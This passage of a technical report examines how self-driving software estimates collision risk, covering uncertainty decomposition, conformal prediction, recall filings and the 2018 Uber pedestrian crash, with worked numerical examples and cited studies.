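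A tolerated risk of 0.3 is less dangerous than it sounds because it is the risk of following one path for 4 s without reacting, and CoSel checks again every 0.2 s. Its estimates also tend to be too high. In validation tests, collisions occurred in 24% of cases with a predicted risk of 0.35. If no path passes, CoSel accepts one that would still let the car brake safely to a stop after the next 0.4 s.

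Li and colleagues also count predicted collisions in which the ego vehicle is standing still, so their method does not treat stopping in someone else's path as safe. Their results support this choice, since the ego vehicle was stationary or hit from behind in 19 of CoSel's 31 collisions with other road users. However, when no path offers even a safe stop, CoSel picks the one with the lowest speed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not minimise the predicted risk. In an intersection, it could repeat the Cruise car's mistake.

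### The cost of needless braking

A car that always brakes for B does so needlessly in eight encounters out of ten, as noted earlier, and in 98 out of 100 if the true probability of a cut-in is only 0.02. If it never passes a vehicle that might cut in, it will follow B at 10 m/s and take 100 s to travel each kilometre instead of 67 s.

Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how bad a collision is compared with a needless slowdown. If the ego vehicle could decide only once, braking would be better at a cut-in probability of 0.2 if a collision were more than 4 times as bad as a needless slowdown, and at 0.02 if it were more than 49 times as bad. Almost anyone would put the ratio higher than 49, so the faulty predictor would not change the decision. Holding speed beside B is reasonable only because the car can still brake later.

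Needless braking can also injure people. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that NHTSA had opened an earlier investigation of Zoox in May 2024, after its vehicles braked unexpectedly and two rear-end collisions injured motorcyclists. The agency closed it in April 2025, the month of the Las Vegas crash, after Zoox recalled 258 vehicles for a software update. The simple version of the running example leaves out the road user behind the car, but a complete account of the risk of braking has to include that person.

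Simulations by Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of the delay. When the other vehicle turned right and never crossed the ego vehicle's path, their pipeline took 9.16 s to get through the intersection, while the constant-speed planner took 7.40 s. An empty intersection takes about 6.2 s. Some of the difference may come from the planners themselves rather than how they treat risk.

A rule that is too strict can stop a car altogether. Li and colleagues found that near an intersection the predicted futures cover so much of the road that avoiding all of them would rule out most ways of moving. Even with its tolerance of 0.3, CoSel got stuck or ran out of time on 18 of 85 test routes, and on 30 when it could not accept a path that left room only for a safe stop.

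### What the recall filings leave out

None of the companies discloses a probability, a risk threshold or the list of intents its software considered. Zoox calls its prediction "inaccurately confident" without saying how confident it was or what level would have been right. Waymo left the field for the defect's cause empty. Cruise says its software chose the less serious of two risks. This suggests that the software compared severities, but Cruise doesn't say whether it also considered how likely each collision was.

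This makes it impossible to tell which part of the risk estimate failed. The Zoox robotaxi would have steered right if its predictor had given the other car a 99% chance of proceeding and its planner had used a weighted sum. It might have done the same at 60% if the planner considered only the most likely intent. The word "confident" suggests the first explanation, and the remedy would then be a better predictor. If the second is correct, a better predictor would not fix the fault in the planner.

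According to NHTSA's summary of the Cruise defect, quoted by Carrier Management (2022), the software might "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" when a road user suddenly changes course. The summary also leaves open whether the fault lay in prediction or response, and better predictions alone would not fix a slow response.

Cruise says its fix improved prediction "in various ways", while Waymo and Zoox say only that new software addressed the problem. The filings also omit the distances and times that would show when each prediction went wrong and which manoeuvres were still possible then. Without them, an outsider can't calculate the risk that any of these cars should have reported.

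## Telling chance from ignorance in a predicted path

A prediction can be too confident because the software understates how much drivers in the same position differ, or because it has learned too little about scenes like the one ahead. Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident prediction" could describe either. The difference matters because a car can wait for an undecided driver to commit, but waiting doesn't help if the software will misread what the driver does next. Researchers can estimate both kinds of uncertainty, but their estimates of the software's ignorance are much less reliable.

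### Five networks predict one car

Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, estimated both kinds of uncertainty on highD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German highways. Their software uses 3 s of a car's and its neighbours' movement to predict the car's next 5 s.

For each moment of those 5 s, a neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the car's acceleration and for its rate of turn. The software draws 16 sets of values from these distributions and runs each through a bicycle model, like the one in iPrism, to get 16 possible paths. The spread of the paths estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is how differently cars may behave after the same three seconds.

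A single network gives no sign of what it hasn't learned. Chugh and Dorn therefore trained an ensemble of five on the same data, with different random starting values and slightly different designs. Where the data settle the answer, the five should predict much the same thing. Where the data are thin, each network fills the gap in its own way, and their disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. (A cheaper variant, called Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network 20 times and switches off a random part of it each time.)

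The law of total covariance combines the two estimates. Suppose that three networks predict how far car B will have moved towards the ego vehicle's lane one second from now:

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.2 m | 0.20 m² |
| Network 2 | 0.5 m | 0.25 m² |
| Network 3 | 1.1 m | 0.30 m² |

The aleatoric part is the average of the variances, 0.25 m². The epistemic part is the variance of the means. The means average 0.6 m and differ from that by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 m, so their variance is (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25)/3 = 0.14 m². The total variance is 0.39 m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.62 m.

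If network k is right, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ², the expected squared distance between B and the overall average μ̄ is σₖ² + (μₖ − μ̄)². Averaging this over the networks gives the total variance as the sum of the two parts. For positions in two dimensions, covariance matrices replace the variances and also show whether forward and sideways errors tend to occur together.

The same arithmetic works for B's intent. If all three networks give a cut-in a probability of 0.2, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, all of it aleatoric. If they give 0.02, 0.08 and 0.50, the average is still 0.2 and the total variance is still 0.16, but 0.046 of it comes from disagreement among the networks. A planner that receives only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

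Many researchers use entropy instead of variance. In this example, entropy attributes nearly the same share, 29%, to disagreement. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that both versions follow from one principle, with different ways of scoring a wrong prediction.

### Widening the region until it covers the truth

The software can use the total spread to draw a region around each predicted position that should contain the car 95% of the time. The regions from Chugh and Dorn's ensemble contained it only 62% of the time. Regions based on disagreement alone contained it 25% of the time for five networks of identical design and 42% for five of varied design.

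Conformal prediction corrects such regions using past errors. Chugh and Dorn applied it as follows:

1. Set aside 685 recorded scenes that played no part in training.
2. For each scene and each future moment, measure how far the car ended up from its predicted position, and divide by the predicted spread in that direction. An error of 2 m counts as 2 if the spread was 1 m and as 1 if it was 2 m.
3. For each future moment, sort the 685 scores and take the one at rank 0.95 × 686, rounded up, which is the 652nd smallest.
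4. Multiply the predicted spread in every new scene by that score, and use the result as the region.

If the new scene comes from the same kind of traffic as the 685, its score is equally likely to take any of the 686 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 652nd smallest of the old scores is therefore at least 652/686, just over 95%. This holds even if the network predicts poorly, but the region will then be wide.

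| | Coverage before | Coverage after | Average width before | Average width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 62.0% | 95.4% | 1.57 m | 2.11 m |
| One network with dropout | 67.5% | 95.7% | 2.24 m | 2.61 m |

Both methods reach the target, and the ensemble does so with smaller regions. It also predicts more accurately than a single ordinary network, with an average position error of 0.44 m instead of 0.56 m. The "before" figures are less certain, because Chugh and Dorn also describe a plot in which the uncorrected regions come close to the target coverage near the 95% level, which doesn't fit a coverage of 62%.

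The 95% applies to each future moment separately. A car may be inside its region after one second and outside it after three, so the share of paths that stay inside throughout can be lower than 95%.

The correction also fixes coverage only at the level it is set for. Chugh and Dorn compared stated and actual coverage at 19 levels from 5% to 95%. For the ensemble, the average gap was 12 percentage points before the correction and 11 after. This matters for a planner that calculates collision probability by integrating over the whole distribution of positions, because a correct 95% region doesn't make the rest of the distribution correct.

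### Regions larger than the road

Highway driving is an easy case. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* applies conformal prediction to nuPlan, a dataset of mostly urban driving, and predicts 8 s ahead. It calibrates separately for each type of scene. It aims to cover whole paths by using a copula, a function that describes how errors at different moments are related.

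| Type of scene | Coverage at 80% target | Average area | Coverage at 95% target | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 29 m² | 99.0% | 529 m² |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 84.8% | 41 m² | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Lane changes | 82.7% | 69 m² | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersections | 83.0% | 303 m² | 95.8% | 1,313 m² |

(The study labels the second row "roundabout", but the scenes in it are pick-up and drop-off areas.)

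At intersections, the 95% region has the same area as 375 m of traffic lane, so no planner could avoid it and still cross. Even the 80% region equals 87 m of lane. The coverage figures are also generous, because a path counts as covered if it stays within the region around any one of several predicted paths. Since that predicted path can't be identified in advance, a planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them.

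The researchers therefore also calculate how long each prediction stays usable. At the 80% target, this is 3.9 s in normal driving, 1.1 s at intersections and 0.8 s in lane changes. These times depend on a cut-off that the researchers chose, but a prediction usable for only 0.8 s would run out before car B finished a 1.5 s lane change. In one intersection scene, a vehicle turned left while every predicted path had it moving one lane to the right.

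### Checking the predicted risk against what happened

Coverage tests only the predicted positions, but the planner acts on an estimate of risk. Checking that estimate means collecting all the moments when the software gave a collision probability of, say, 0.1 and seeing whether a collision followed in about a tenth of them. CoSel's validation, described in the previous section, did something like this. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, who ran such a check in May, say in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) that these checks are still unusual for planners in operation.

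The researchers tested a small simulated robot instead of a car. It had to travel 36 m along a featureless corridor full of walking pedestrians. At every step, its planner compared 400 possible sets of commands, estimated the collision risk of each and rejected any above a limit. The researchers deliberately understated or overstated the uncertainty about where the pedestrians would go and about the robot's own position. They ran each setting at least 100 times and recorded the planner's predicted risk for the next step and whether the robot then overlapped with a pedestrian.

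These are the results for the densest crowd:

| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted risk per step | Steps with a collision | Log loss | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.8% | 1.04 | 88% |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.3% | 1.16 | 47% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.13 | 95% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.20 | 67% |

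The predicted risk was too low in all four settings, by a factor of about 50 in the first and 2.6 in the third. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the planner gave to what then happened, so confident errors increase it sharply. Always predicting a risk of 4.8%, whatever the scene, would give a log loss of about 0.19. The planner's log loss was more than five times higher than that when it assumed too little uncertainty about the pedestrians.

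The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, varies much less between the settings, from 0.035 to 0.053. It barely changes when a predicted risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, so it is a poor guide to risk estimates for rare crashes.

The distorted inputs, which Serfling and colleagues blame, probably don't explain the whole gap. The predictions cover only the next 0.05 s, in which a pedestrian walks about 5 cm. Uncertainty about where people are going can hardly cause a fiftyfold error over that distance. The planner's risk formula, or a wrong estimate of the robot's position, seems a more likely cause. A car beside B also needs estimates for two or three seconds ahead, and the test doesn't show how good those are.

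When the uncertainty about the pedestrians was too large, the robot was cautious and slow and reached its goal in 95% of runs. When the researchers also enlarged the uncertainty about the robot's own position, the predicted risk halved, the robot sped up and the success rate fell to 67%. They attribute this to probability dilution, the effect that can make a car with a worse sensor look safer. But when the uncertainty about the pedestrians was too small, enlarging the position uncertainty cut the success rate even more, from 88% to 47%, so the harm apparently doesn't depend on enlarging both. The setting they changed also affects how the robot locates itself, so its position estimate may simply have become worse.

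### Coverage that holds only on average

Suppose 98% of the scenes on a road are ordinary and the regions cover 97% of them, while the other 2% are cut-ins and the regions miss every one. The overall coverage is 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 95%, so the predictor meets its target even though it fails in every cut-in, where the ego vehicle most needs a reliable prediction.

Calibrating each type of scene separately, as the nuPlan study does, helps when the car can recognise the type. For B it can't, because it has yet to predict whether this is a lane change. Rare types also provide few examples. A 95% region requires at least 19 past errors, and with exactly 19 it must extend to the largest one. A 99.9% region requires at least 999.

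Conformal prediction also assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new scene with any of the old ones wouldn't change the probabilities. This fails if a car is calibrated in one city and then used in another where people drive differently. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a version whose guarantee holds as long as the new traffic differs from the old by no more than an amount the developer chooses, though choosing a larger amount makes the regions wider. Other methods adjust the regions while the car is driving, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one recent method of this kind only guarantees an average over a long run. A car could meet that guarantee even with a cluster of misses at one intersection.

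The ego vehicle's own behavior can also break the guarantee. Suppose the calibration scenes come from cars that rarely gave way to a vehicle in B's position. If the ego vehicle now slows down whenever B's region touches its lane, it opens a gap that more drivers will use to cut in. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and illustrates it with a pedestrian who decides whether to cross by watching how the car approaches. The car plans around the pedestrian's region, but the size that region needs depends on the plan, because the plan affects what the pedestrian does.

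Binny and Dixit (2025) measured the effect in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, using simulated vehicles that avoid one another. With two vehicles, regions calibrated once missed the true position in 0.3% of cases, far below the 15% allowed, and the ego vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles, all using such regions, the miss rate was 40.4%, although only 10% was allowed. Reactions from other road users can therefore make regions much too large or much too small, and engineers cannot tell which from the calibration data.

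To fix this, they repeatedly drive with the new regions, record how the others respond, retrain the predictor and recalibrate. After four rounds, the miss rates were within the target in both settings, at 4.1% and 7.1%, and 97% of runs succeeded. Without retraining, the three-vehicle version had a miss rate of 11.0%, and its regions started to change again when the rounds continued.

The guarantee in this method holds only once the regions have settled. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a guarantee that holds in every round. They calculate how far a new plan could push the pedestrian off the old path and add that distance to the region. This requires a limit on how strongly pedestrians react to cars and a starting region already known to be safe, both of which would be hard to establish on a real street.

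### Networks that agree and are wrong

An ensemble detects ignorance only if that ignorance makes its networks disagree. Suppose the training data contained no lamps like B's flashing indicator from the first section. If the networks' input leaves out the lamp, or all five networks have learned to ignore it, each will give a cut-in the usual probability of 0.2. Their disagreement will be zero, although they lack the one fact that would settle whether B will cut in.

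Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this can happen however much data the developers collect. The proof uses a hidden coin and two kinds of situation. In the first, outcomes are random and independent of the coin. In the second, the coin determines the outcome. Even a million training examples of the first kind reveal nothing about the coin, but one example of the second kind reveals everything about it. Similarly, another million recordings without the new lamp would not help car B, but one recording of a car that uses it could be enough.

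Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. Disagreement within an ensemble can fail to measure the second part at all. In one of the two training regimes that Young analyses, the networks converge on the same answer, so their disagreement falls to zero even though the ignorance remains. In the other, which is closer to an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset, disagreement reflects the networks' random starting values, and its size depends on a setting the developers choose.

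Chugh and Dorn's results support the same conclusion. Varying the designs of the five networks raised the coverage of the disagreement regions from 25% to 42% on the same traffic and training data. Some of the gain may come from better predictions, since the varied networks were also more accurate. Still, a measure of what the data don't determine shouldn't depend so much on how the networks are designed.

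Conformal prediction doesn't solve this problem either. If the calibration scenes lack the new lamp, no past error reflects it. (An actor that the sensors miss altogether has no predicted path, so neither method applies to it.)

### The turn signal that nobody recorded

Chugh and Dorn call the aleatoric part of their uncertainty irreducible, meaning that better prediction can't remove it, and they count drivers' intentions among its sources. But their networks receive only how the cars accelerate and turn, not their indicator lights, so whatever an indicator would reveal about a driver's plans is counted as chance.

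*Two-Stream Networks for Lane-Change Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles* (2020) notes that most earlier lane-change predictors used distances, speeds and angles. Surprisingly few, it adds, used the visible cues that human drivers rely on.

In a made-up example, half of the drivers who cut in from B's position signal first, and 2% of those who stay in their lane have left their indicator on. The probability of a cut-in is then 0.86 if B is signalling and 0.11 if it is not. On average, the variance of the outcome falls from 0.16 to 0.10, so a camera that can read the indicator removes over a third of the supposedly irreducible part. It can't remove the rest. Drivers differ widely in their use of indicators, and some switch them on only after they have started to move over, as *The PREVENTION Challenge* (2020) reports. Sensors also can't detect a decision that a driver hasn't made yet.

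*JUCAL* (2026) states the general rule that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more measurements per example reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The extra measurements often also increase epistemic uncertainty. A network that uses turn indicators has to learn about hazard lights, broken bulbs and reflections of the sun, so some of the uncertainty that seemed to come from chance now comes from ignorance.

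Alamri and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers. Some doubt that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic makes sense, or consider the division too crude. Others defend it and blame particular mathematical formulas for the apparent failures. Alamri and colleagues argue that measures of uncertainty follow from choices about the model and how to score it, so nobody needs to settle on a definition first. Their formula also contains a third term for the gap between the model and reality, which would reveal the error when five networks agree but are wrong. Unlike the other two terms, it normally can't be calculated, because that would require knowing the true probabilities.

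Critics are right that the label "irreducible" depends on a model and its inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that noise in one model can be structure in a richer one. But a self-driving car can't change its sensors or software in the next two seconds, so chance and ignorance still call for different responses.

### Keeping options open or falling back

If the 0.2 for car B is aleatoric and well calibrated, the planner can rely on it. The ego vehicle can follow a contingency plan, holding its speed or slowing slightly while it monitors B. This plan depends on the software recognising a cut-in when one begins.

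If the 0.2 is the average of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.50, the software is unsure what cars like B do and may also misread B's first sideways movement. That makes it risky to wait and see. The ego vehicle should instead follow a rule that doesn't use the probability, such as treating the cut-in as certain. Here that means braking at 1.0 m/s² straight away, which has little downside. The fallback needs more thought at an intersection, where stopping may itself be dangerous.

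Switching to a fallback at a fixed threshold also has drawbacks. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that such thresholds depend on the scenario and on hand-picked values. When they simulated intersections without traffic lights, an existing method that switches to a recovery mode at a threshold failed to cross in time on 42% of drives.

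Their own system gradually adjusts the safety limits on the car's steering and acceleration. Five networks estimate how well a planned action will turn out, emphasizing the worst quarter of outcomes, and the software splits the variance of these estimates into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. It tightens the limits when the total variance is high and loosens them when it is low. In dense traffic, two versions of the system completed 86% and 87% of left turns, compared with 82% for the best existing method. Collisions and other violations ended 8% and 9% of the drives, compared with at least 16% for the other methods.

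Yet the software adds the two parts before using them, so the car reacts the same way to an unpredictable driver and an unfamiliar scene. The limits are looser than the standard ones whenever the total is below its 95th percentile, which by definition is nearly always. If all five networks agree about a scene that none of them has learned, their agreement lowers the total and loosens the limits. A safer design would tighten the limits when the networks disagree, but would never loosen them beyond what the car could still correct by braking.

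## Judging the danger of an object the sensors missed

The methods for separating randomness from lack of knowledge don't help when perception misses an object or mislabels it, because prediction and planning then use an incorrect description of the scene. The car may still detect the error if data from one sensor conflicts with data from the others. It then has to assess whether the conflict matters for safety, because many such errors are harmless.

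### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists how the software interpreted her as the car approached at about 44 mph:

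| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
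| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle that kept its label would follow its lane. Neither prediction describes a person walking across the road. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

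These errors left too little time to brake. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car could have stopped if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact, but at that moment the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 s before impact but suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

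The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator failing to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment was one of the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

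After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and made its software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also added crossing the road to the possible goals the software considers for pedestrians away from crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 s before the original impact and braked in time.

### Comparing one sensor with another

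Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, although it kept changing its mind about what was in front of it. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, describe a monitor that looks for contradictions of this kind. It takes the lists of objects from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that fuses them, and compares the lists in pairs. A pair fails a test if

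- the two lists contain different numbers of objects in the area that both sensors cover,
- the positions of a matched object differ by 2.5 m or more, or
- a matched object has two different labels.

Another version of the monitor also compares each list with the same sensor's previous list. A changed label would fail that comparison, so this version would probably have reported a fault several seconds before the impact in Tempe.

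A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. So the monitor works out the most likely set of faults from all 18 test results, allowing for tests that miss a fault or raise a false alarm. The researchers tried it in simulation on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. With their most accurate algorithm, 85% of the faults the monitor reported were real, and it found 67% of the faults that occurred.

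### How much risk the error adds

A car that made an emergency stop after every failed test would be hard to use, and Uber's delay was a crude way to avoid that. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to react only when the error endangers the path that the car is about to take. Their method has four steps:

1. A monitor reports which part of perception has probably failed.
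2. The software builds plausible alternative scenes. If the radar has detected a car that the camera missed, for example, the alternative scenes contain that car, with some uncertainty about its position, speed and type.
3. A prediction network generates many possible futures for the scene as perceived and for the alternatives, taking the ego vehicle's plan into account.
4. A cost function scores the danger in each future, for instance from the time to collision.

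Let X be the cost in the perceived scene, Y the cost in the alternative scene and θ a danger threshold. The relative scenario risk is

R = P(Y > θ | X ≤ θ)

This is the chance that the alternative scene exceeds the threshold when the perceived scene does not. The right threshold, θ, differs between a motorway and a traffic jam, so the researchers set it at a high percentile of X, such as the 90th. The alternative scene then counts as dangerous if it is worse than nearly every outcome the car predicts from the scene it perceives.

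### Ten futures with and without car B

Suppose perception has missed car B, which is 12 m ahead in the left lane at 10 m/s. The ego vehicle detects a slow van further ahead and plans to change to the left lane while holding 15 m/s. Let the cost be 0 if the time to collision is 3 s or more, rising linearly to 1 at contact. If B stays in its lane, the gap two seconds from now will be 2 m and the time to collision 0.4 s, which gives a cost of 0.87. The table shows invented costs for that moment in ten futures. In the third and seventh, B cuts in to the right and leaves the left lane free.

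| Future | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as perceived | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Y, with B added | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Nine of the ten perceived costs are at most 0.30, so θ = 0.30. In seven of those nine futures, the cost with B is higher than 0.30, so R = 7/9 ≈ 0.78.

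This calculation uses pairs of costs, one with B and one without B in the same future. The real method draws the futures of the two scenes separately, so it has ten values of X and ten of Y but no pairs. To find out what it can still conclude, the researchers use a copula, which here describes how the two costs move together. Let p be the share of X values that are at most θ (here 0.9) and v the share of Y values that are at most θ (here 0.2). The copula C(p, v) gives the probability that both are at most θ in the same future, so

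R = 1 − C(p, v)/p

Without pairs, C is unknown, but it always lies within certain limits:

max(p + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(p, v) ≤ min(p, v)

The share of cases in which both costs are low can't exceed the share in which the less often low cost is low. It also can't be less than the sum of the two costs' separate shares minus 1. In the example, C is between 0.1 and 0.2, so R is between 0.78 and 0.89. The method uses the lower figure, so it doesn't have to estimate how the two costs vary together.

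For a missed object, the lower figure is usually the right one. Both cost functions that the researchers tested depend only on the most dangerous actor, so adding an actor can't lower the cost as long as the others behave as before. Every future that is safe with B is then also safe without it, and R is exactly 1 − v/p. For the same reason, R doesn't capture the danger when the software reports an obstacle that doesn't exist. Removing this "ghost" can't raise the cost, so R is zero, even though a car that brakes hard for a ghost may be hit from behind.

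### When the alarm sounds

Ten samples give only a rough idea of p and v. For n samples from each scene and a permitted error rate α, the method allows for a sampling error of

ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2n))

It raises the threshold from the p-th to the (p + ε)-th percentile of the X samples and adds ε to the share of Y samples below it. If v⁺ is the result, the alarm sounds when

1 − v⁺/p > γ

where γ is the relative scenario risk that the developer tolerates. In the experiments, γ was 0.9 and α was 0.1. With p = 0.9, the alarm therefore needs v⁺ below 0.09. Ten samples give an ε of 0.39, so the alarm could never sound, whatever the samples showed. It takes at least 185 samples before it can. The researchers used 1,000, for which ε is 0.039, and the alarm then sounds if fewer than about 5% of the alternative futures stay below the raised threshold.

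In the example with car B, the alarm would not sound even with unlimited samples, because 0.78 is less than 0.9. Yet the ego vehicle will hit B in eight out of ten futures if it carries out its plan. With γ set to 0.9, the alarm sounds only if almost every alternative future is dangerous, which suits a stopped car in the lane ahead better than a moving car that may get out of the way. Lowering γ to 0.7 would trigger the alarm for B but also cause more false alarms elsewhere.

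The formula has a different problem at p = 0.99, the setting with the best results. With 1,000 samples, it gives a percentile above 100, so as printed it would never trigger an alarm unless the car drew about 15,000 samples. The tested software must have handled this case differently. A simple fix would be to use the largest of the 1,000 perceived costs as the threshold, since it almost certainly exceeds the true 99th percentile.

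### The same missed car on three roads

The danger of a perception error depends on the situation. In each row below, the ego vehicle fails to detect the same car B at the same distance and speed. For simplicity, the perceived costs from the other traffic are always those in the table of ten futures.

| Situation | Futures with a collision | Relative scenario risk |
|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is about to move into B's lane | 8 of 10 | 0.78 |
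| The ego vehicle keeps to its own lane | 2 of 10 | 0.22 |
| A solid barrier separates the lanes | 0 of 10 | 0 |

A test of the detector alone would count the same error three times. The relative scenario risk also changes with the ego vehicle's plan, so the vehicle has to recompute it before each lane change or turn.

A low score does not mean the car is safe, because θ depends on the perceived scene. Antonante and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts in sharply while perception underestimates the speed of a distant cyclist. The cut-in is dangerous, but the ego vehicle has perceived it correctly and the error about the cyclist adds almost no danger, so their method raises no alarm. This is sensible if the planner is already dealing with the cut-in.

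It could be a mistake, however, if perception has missed a pedestrian. The cut-in has already raised the threshold, so the added danger from the pedestrian may not exceed it. On a quiet road the threshold is lower, and even a slight increase in danger can trigger the alarm.

### A test on 100 perception failures

The researchers inserted errors into 100 simulated scenes from nuPlan. In 35 scenes the software missed an object, and in 30 it detected one that wasn't there. In another 30 it got a speed, heading, size or traffic-light colour wrong, and in the remaining five it got the self-driving car's own position wrong. Some errors lasted the whole 20 s and others came and went. The car collided with something in 24 scenes.

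Precision is the share of flagged scenes that ended in a collision, and recall is the share of collisions that the method flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last row was calculated for this report as a comparison.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk, p = 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 4.7 s |
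| Relative scenario risk, p = 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 5.3 s |
| Collision probability above 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 4.3 s |
| Worst-case reachability | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 7.1 s |
| An alarm in every scene | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.39 | – |

At its best setting, the method caught 22 of the 24 collisions and raised five false alarms. Several of the false alarms came from errors about an actor that was close to the ego vehicle but never hit it. The median warning time was 3.0 s, well above the approximately 1.2 s a car needs to brake from 50 km/h for a stationary obstacle. Each estimate took 0.29 s on average, and predicting trajectories took up three quarters of that time. The simulated car didn't act on the alarms, so the test doesn't show how many collisions they would have prevented.

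The researchers emphasise that the F1 score is twice that of the best baseline, but neither baseline does much better than raising an alarm in every scene. The collision-probability baseline flagged 79 scenes in which the predicted chance of a collision was above 99%, and no collision followed in 57 of them. These predictions are badly calibrated, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-calibrated collision probability would perform.

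The alternative scenes are a bigger reason for caution, because the researchers made them by adding a little noise to the true scene from the simulator, rather than generating them with a monitor. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 m in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. The test therefore shows that a car can estimate the importance of an error when it has a nearly correct version of the scene. If a monitor first had to identify the fault and succeeded 67% of the time, as in the Apollo simulations, the combination would catch about 62% of the collisions. This estimate is rough, because a monitor would have several chances to identify an error that persists.

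### Assuming that both drivers want to crash

The reachability method in the table comes from *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (Topan, Leung and colleagues, 2022). It starts from all the positions in which two vehicles overlap and works backwards in time. A situation belongs to the "safety zone" if any combination of steering, braking and accelerating by the two vehicles would make them collide within the horizon. This set is far wider than the set of situations in which a crash is unavoidable.

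The method uses neither probabilities nor the ego vehicle's plan. Car B is in the zone in the first two rows of the three-road table, because two cars in neighbouring lanes could always swerve into each other. A nearby car that is pulling away quickly is outside the zone. Software can calculate the zone in advance and look up the answer in 0.01 s while the car is driving. Antonante and colleagues consider the method too conservative because it flagged 94 of the 100 scenes in the nuPlan test.

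Topan and colleagues, however, designed the zone to define which objects a detector has to get right when engineers test it separately from the planner. For that purpose, leaving out one dangerous object would undermine the safety argument, whereas including a harmless one only makes the test stricter. Their worked example also covers the ghosts that relative scenario risk overlooks, by requiring that a detector never report a non-existent vehicle that could make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s².

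In a follow-up, *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition*, the group acknowledges that the zones are typically larger than necessary and uses information about manoeuvres to shrink them. This brings the method somewhat closer to that of Antonante and colleagues, which takes the whole plan into account.

### When every sensor is wrong

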